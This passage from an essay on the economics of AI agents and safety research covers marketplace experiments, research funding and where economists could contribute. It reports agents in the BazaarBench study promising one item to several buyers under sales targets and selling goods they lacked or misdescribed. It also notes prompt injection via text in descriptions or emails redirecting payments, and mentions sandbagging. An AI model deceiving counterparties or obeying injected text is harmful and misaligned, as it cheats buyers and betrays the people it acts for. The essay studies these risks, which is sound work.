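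Liang also considers a platform that has more data about some people than about others. The platform is more likely to match the searcher with someone from the group with more data, even if the two groups are otherwise identical. When there are enough traits, it almost always does. People would then have to give up their privacy to be found.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up to Project Deal, found a similar problem among real people. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and their AI agents then traded the books. The agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as the employees 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the employees' tastes. A longer chat might fix that, though better bargaining would not.

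### Poor service and real danger

Most of these failures are consumer welfare problems. Someone whose AI agent accepts the first offer, overpays by $2.45 or chooses a dull book loses a little, and can return the item or switch to another agent. Manipulation is also a safety problem, because the same weakness exists outside shops. If a sentence in a restaurant's description can redirect a payment, a sentence in an email might redirect payments made by an AI agent that manages a company's accounts. Shared errors become a safety problem when they can set off a crash that hurts people who never used an AI agent.

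An AI agent can also endanger others by serving its owner too well. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 AI agents each. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied each market and let a different model control 20 of the agents for another week. In some copies, these 20 agents had ordinary instructions, which included listing only what they owned and describing it truthfully. In others, they were also told to exploit other traders. The table shows how many of their agreed sales went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated.

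| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 55% |

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had asked the agents to break any rules. The platform made this easy because it had no rule reserving an item once a seller had accepted an offer, but a marketplace could quickly add one.

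Instructions to exploit others raised the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly by getting them to sell things they never had. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse to buy, the increase was only from $17.65 to $18.18. This is probably the best evidence that market rules can make AI agents safer as well as more efficient, since inspection would remove nearly all the profit from cheating without changing the models. Inspection would not help with harm that a buyer can't see.

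### Tests that would answer the question

In the most useful experiment, a marketplace would randomly choose which shoppers get an AI agent and which shop for themselves, then compare the prices, the time spent, the returns, and whether people still wanted their purchases a month later. Asking people if they are satisfied is not enough, because Project Deal's participants didn't notice that weaker agents had cost them money.

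Researchers could also have strong and weak models trade the same goods under several sets of rules, such as free haggling, offers that all appear at a deadline, and second-price auctions. If the weaker model's disadvantage almost disappeared in the auctions, a marketplace could protect people without giving everyone the best model. If the disadvantage remained, the weaker model would probably be misjudging the goods or its owner's wishes, and new auction rules would do little to fix either problem.

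Crashes need a separate test in a sealed-off market. Researchers could introduce a false news story or a very large sale, then measure how many AI agents stop buying at once and how long prices take to recover. They should run the test first with copies of one model, then with a mixture of models from different companies. If prices recovered no faster with the mixture, encouraging people to use different models would help little, and regulators would have to rely on trading pauses and limits on order size.

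## Does AI safety research neglect economics?

Many of the experiments that would settle these questions require economists and AI safety researchers to work together, which people in both fields say seldom happens. Some complain that economists ignore the dangers of AI, others that safety researchers ignore economics. The evidence that economists came late to the subject is fairly strong. It is harder to tell whether safety researchers use too little economics, because nobody seems to have published a count of their papers, grants or staff by discipline.

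### What economists have studied

Hadfield and Koh observed in 2025 that economists had mostly treated AI as a tool that firms add to production. Economists had studied how fast firms adopt AI, how it affects jobs and how much growth it might bring, but had written much less about software that makes its own deals. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) named three topics that economists had neglected: runaway improvement in AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity, and the use of homo economicus as a blueprint for AI that shares people's values. He cited the economist Joshua Gans, who had made the same complaint about the third topic in 2018.

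More attention from economists would not necessarily mean more concern about AI. Naudé called existential risk from AI science fiction, though he wanted economists to study it anyway. He reasoned that AI systems built to maximise expected utility pose little threat because they are confined to "small worlds", where somebody can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. This reasoning applies much better to a chess program than to an AI agent with a web browser and a company's passwords.

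Economists now give AI far more attention. In July 2026 over 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, as saying that "we are driving in the fog". According to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a notice from a research centre whose directors signed, the statement calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. The statement is about the transformation of the economy, and AI agents that act against their principals' wishes are at most a small part of that.

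The largest recent collection of such research, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), has a similar balance. It contains sixteen studies brought together for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists. Judging by the editors' summary, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, only two are mainly about AI agents, the chapters by Hadfield and Koh and by Shahidi and colleagues. In another, Chad Jones considers how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. Most of the rest are about innovation, work, market power, information and tax. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by the same three editors, lists nine "grand challenges" for economists, one of which is safety risks. Economists no longer ignore advanced AI, but few study what AI agents have an incentive to do.

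### How much economics there is in safety research

AI researchers have used some economic theory from the start. Naudé notes that what economists call a utility function has several names in AI, including reward function, value function and objective function. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions. Both fields rely on this result.

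However, a shared theory of how one agent chooses is only a small part of economics, and it leaves out most of what economists know about delegation, markets and institutions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to measuring how much safety researchers use the rest of economics. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as safety research and sorted them into 17 topics, none of which is economics. The table shows some of the topics.

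| Topic | What it covers | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a neural network | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to do what people want | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | 45 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goals and rational choice | 27 | 1% |
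| Policy and governance | Rules for developers and users | 26 | 1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 9 | 0.4% |

The low numbers for economics are weak evidence of neglect. The topics classify papers by subject, not method, so a paper that applied contract theory to supervision would probably count as scalable oversight. The count also omits economics journals, and the reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears. Even control has only nine papers, although the UK AI Security Institute treats it as one of the two main challenges its research fund exists to address.

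That fund, the Alignment Project, is also the best evidence that safety researchers want more economics. UK AISI lists economic theory and game theory among its research areas, and refers applicants to Hammond and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of the risks from interacting AI systems. The taxonomy divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Economists have studied all three for decades. The institute says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community "currently underrates".

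In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, total funding had reached £27 million. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues. Besides their work on permissions, they plan to study "memory design", or what an AI system should remember and forget. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports that another went to Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, the economists who modelled advice from a possibly misaligned AI. The announcement doesn't divide the money by field. Since no grant exceeded £1 million, these two projects received at most £2 million together, though other economists may be among the other winners.

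Some funders also pay computer scientists and statisticians to use economic ideas. Zhijing Jin will use game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents, funded by a one-year Canadian grant of $165,000 (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard $233,264 to study how to align an AI system with a group of people who may disagree. At Stanford, John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

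It is uncertain how long this support will last. In February, UK AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. A later version of the project page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

### Why the two fields have stayed apart

Academic economists need to publish in economics journals, and this affects which problems they take on. The forum post *Alignment problems for economists* reports that some economists were enthusiastic about alignment but saw it as a career risk, because they didn't understand the computer science and weren't sure their usual journals would take the work. Its author proposed collecting problems that an economist could start on at once. Each should be publishable, need little machine learning and take much longer to solve than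 to explain. The author reasoned that handing a problem to an economist gains little if stating it in economic terms is 90% of the work. The author had no such list at the time, though UK AISI's research agenda now supplies part of one, and doubted that there was much for economists who know no machine learning at all.

Extreme outcomes also fit badly into the models economists like to publish. A typical model involves a tradeoff between two good things, in which a small change in cost produces a small change in the best choice. If one outcome is infinitely bad, the best choice is to avoid it whatever the sacrifice, which leaves nothing to calculate. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Jones gives human lives a large but finite value, and Ely and Szentes published a model in which human consumption falls to zero.

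Economists and safety researchers can miss relevant work in each other's fields because they use different terms for the same ideas. An economist who reads that a model "sandbags" an evaluation may not recognise the familiar problem of a worker who hides his ability so that his boss won't raise his targets. A safety researcher looking for work on deceptive models might not think to search for "adverse selection".

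Some safety researchers also doubt that economists have much to offer. Byrnes, in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence. One of his examples is the division of inputs into labour and capital. Economists have different intuitions about workers and machines, but an AI system that could do everything people do would be manufactured like a machine and work like a person, so neither set of intuitions would be reliable.

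Economists took both sides in the discussion under Byrnes's post. One professor agreed that colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another commenter answered that it is unfair to blame economics, because most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. Byrnes accepted that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken. But he denied that the dispute is about when superintelligence will arrive, since people who expect climate change to do harm in 2100 already take it seriously.

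A third commenter thought that Byrnes's complaint was about some economists, not economics. This seems right, because Byrnes argues like an economist himself. He reasons that when a human population grows, demand and production grow together, and that the same would happen if the newcomers were AI systems. His post is a good reason to distrust an economist's casual forecast about advanced AI, but it has little bearing on whether a theorem about auctions or contracts applies to an AI agent.

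### Is neglect a reason for more effort?

People who want more economics in AI safety often assume that a neglected subject deserves more work. The usual justification is that the first researchers in a field solve the easiest problems. Suppose the value of a field's results grows with the logarithm of the number of papers *n*, so that its total value is *V* × ln(*n*), where *V* stands for how much the subject matters. One more paper then adds about

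*V*/*n*.

Interpretability has about 15 times as many papers as multi-agent safety. By this formula, another paper on multi-agent safety is worth more unless interpretability matters at least 15 times as much. This is a reason to work on the smaller field, but it assumes that the field still has easy and useful problems to solve. A field can also be small because capable people looked at it and found little they could use.

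There are reasonable arguments that this is true of economics. Kulveit argues that economic models often take for granted courts and property rights, which advanced AI could undermine. Developers also cannot yet tell which goals their training has produced, so an economist may design a good contract for goals the agent doesn't have. If this uncertainty is the main obstacle, money spent on interpretability or better training would do more good, and economists could contribute later.

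Another objection, from a commenter on *Alignment problems for economists*, is that a problem that is easy to explain, safe for a career and free of computer science will probably not be very important. The post's author had already argued that this might not matter, since economists who took up such problems would not otherwise work on alignment at all. That is a fair answer about the economists' time, but not about grants. UK AISI turned down more than nine in ten applications, so money given to a minor economics project is not available for a better project elsewhere.

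Even people who want economists to work on AI disagree about what those economists should study. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist who now studies AI progress, writes that academic economics is "dropping the ball" and that the field is still shallow enough for newcomers to make frontier contributions quickly. He wants economists to estimate when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow and what governments should do about it, which would leave them little time to study auctions and contracts.

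The case for more effort is therefore good for particular problems but weak for economics as a whole. It is strongest where economists have a method that safety researchers lack and the answer doesn't depend on knowing an AI agent's preferences.

### Where economists would add most

Liability, insurance and certification are probably the first priorities. Rules in these areas apply to the companies that build and use AI agents, and economists understand well how companies respond to money. Timing also matters because members of Congress are already drafting bills, and a badly designed rule would be hard to change once courts and insurers had adapted to it.

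Economists are also good at measuring effects outside the laboratory. Shoppers who choose to use an AI agent may be busier or richer than those who don't, so comparing the prices the two groups pay wouldn't reliably measure the agent's effect. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, so they could help marketplaces design randomised trials. Becker asks for similar trials of how AI affects technical work, though he warns that getting informative results from them is notoriously difficult.

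Extending Carroll's guarantee to agents with very harmful options requires people who know contract theory well. The resulting theorem would still hold after developers replaced their models.

An AI model that serves millions of people raises a problem economists know from studying voting. Suppose three users rank three possible answers to a sensitive question.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
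|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A developer who trained the model to follow the majority on each pair would teach it a circular preference, even though each user's preferences are consistent. Economists have worked out which voting rules avoid such circles and which other desirable properties each of those rules lacks. Developers who combine many people's ratings face the same choice among rules.

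Finally, somebody has to decide how much to spend on safety. Jones starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, if people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then removing a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills everyone is worth $10,000 a person, more than a tenth of annual US output per head. Agrawal and colleagues summarise his own estimates as showing that the best level of spending probably exceeds 1% of GDP a year, with a baseline of around 16%. Such estimates depend heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which economists need safety researchers to help judge.

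Economists would probably contribute least by running more auctions and bargaining games with whichever model is cheapest. Safety researchers can run these themselves, and developers will often have replaced the model before a journal publishes the results.
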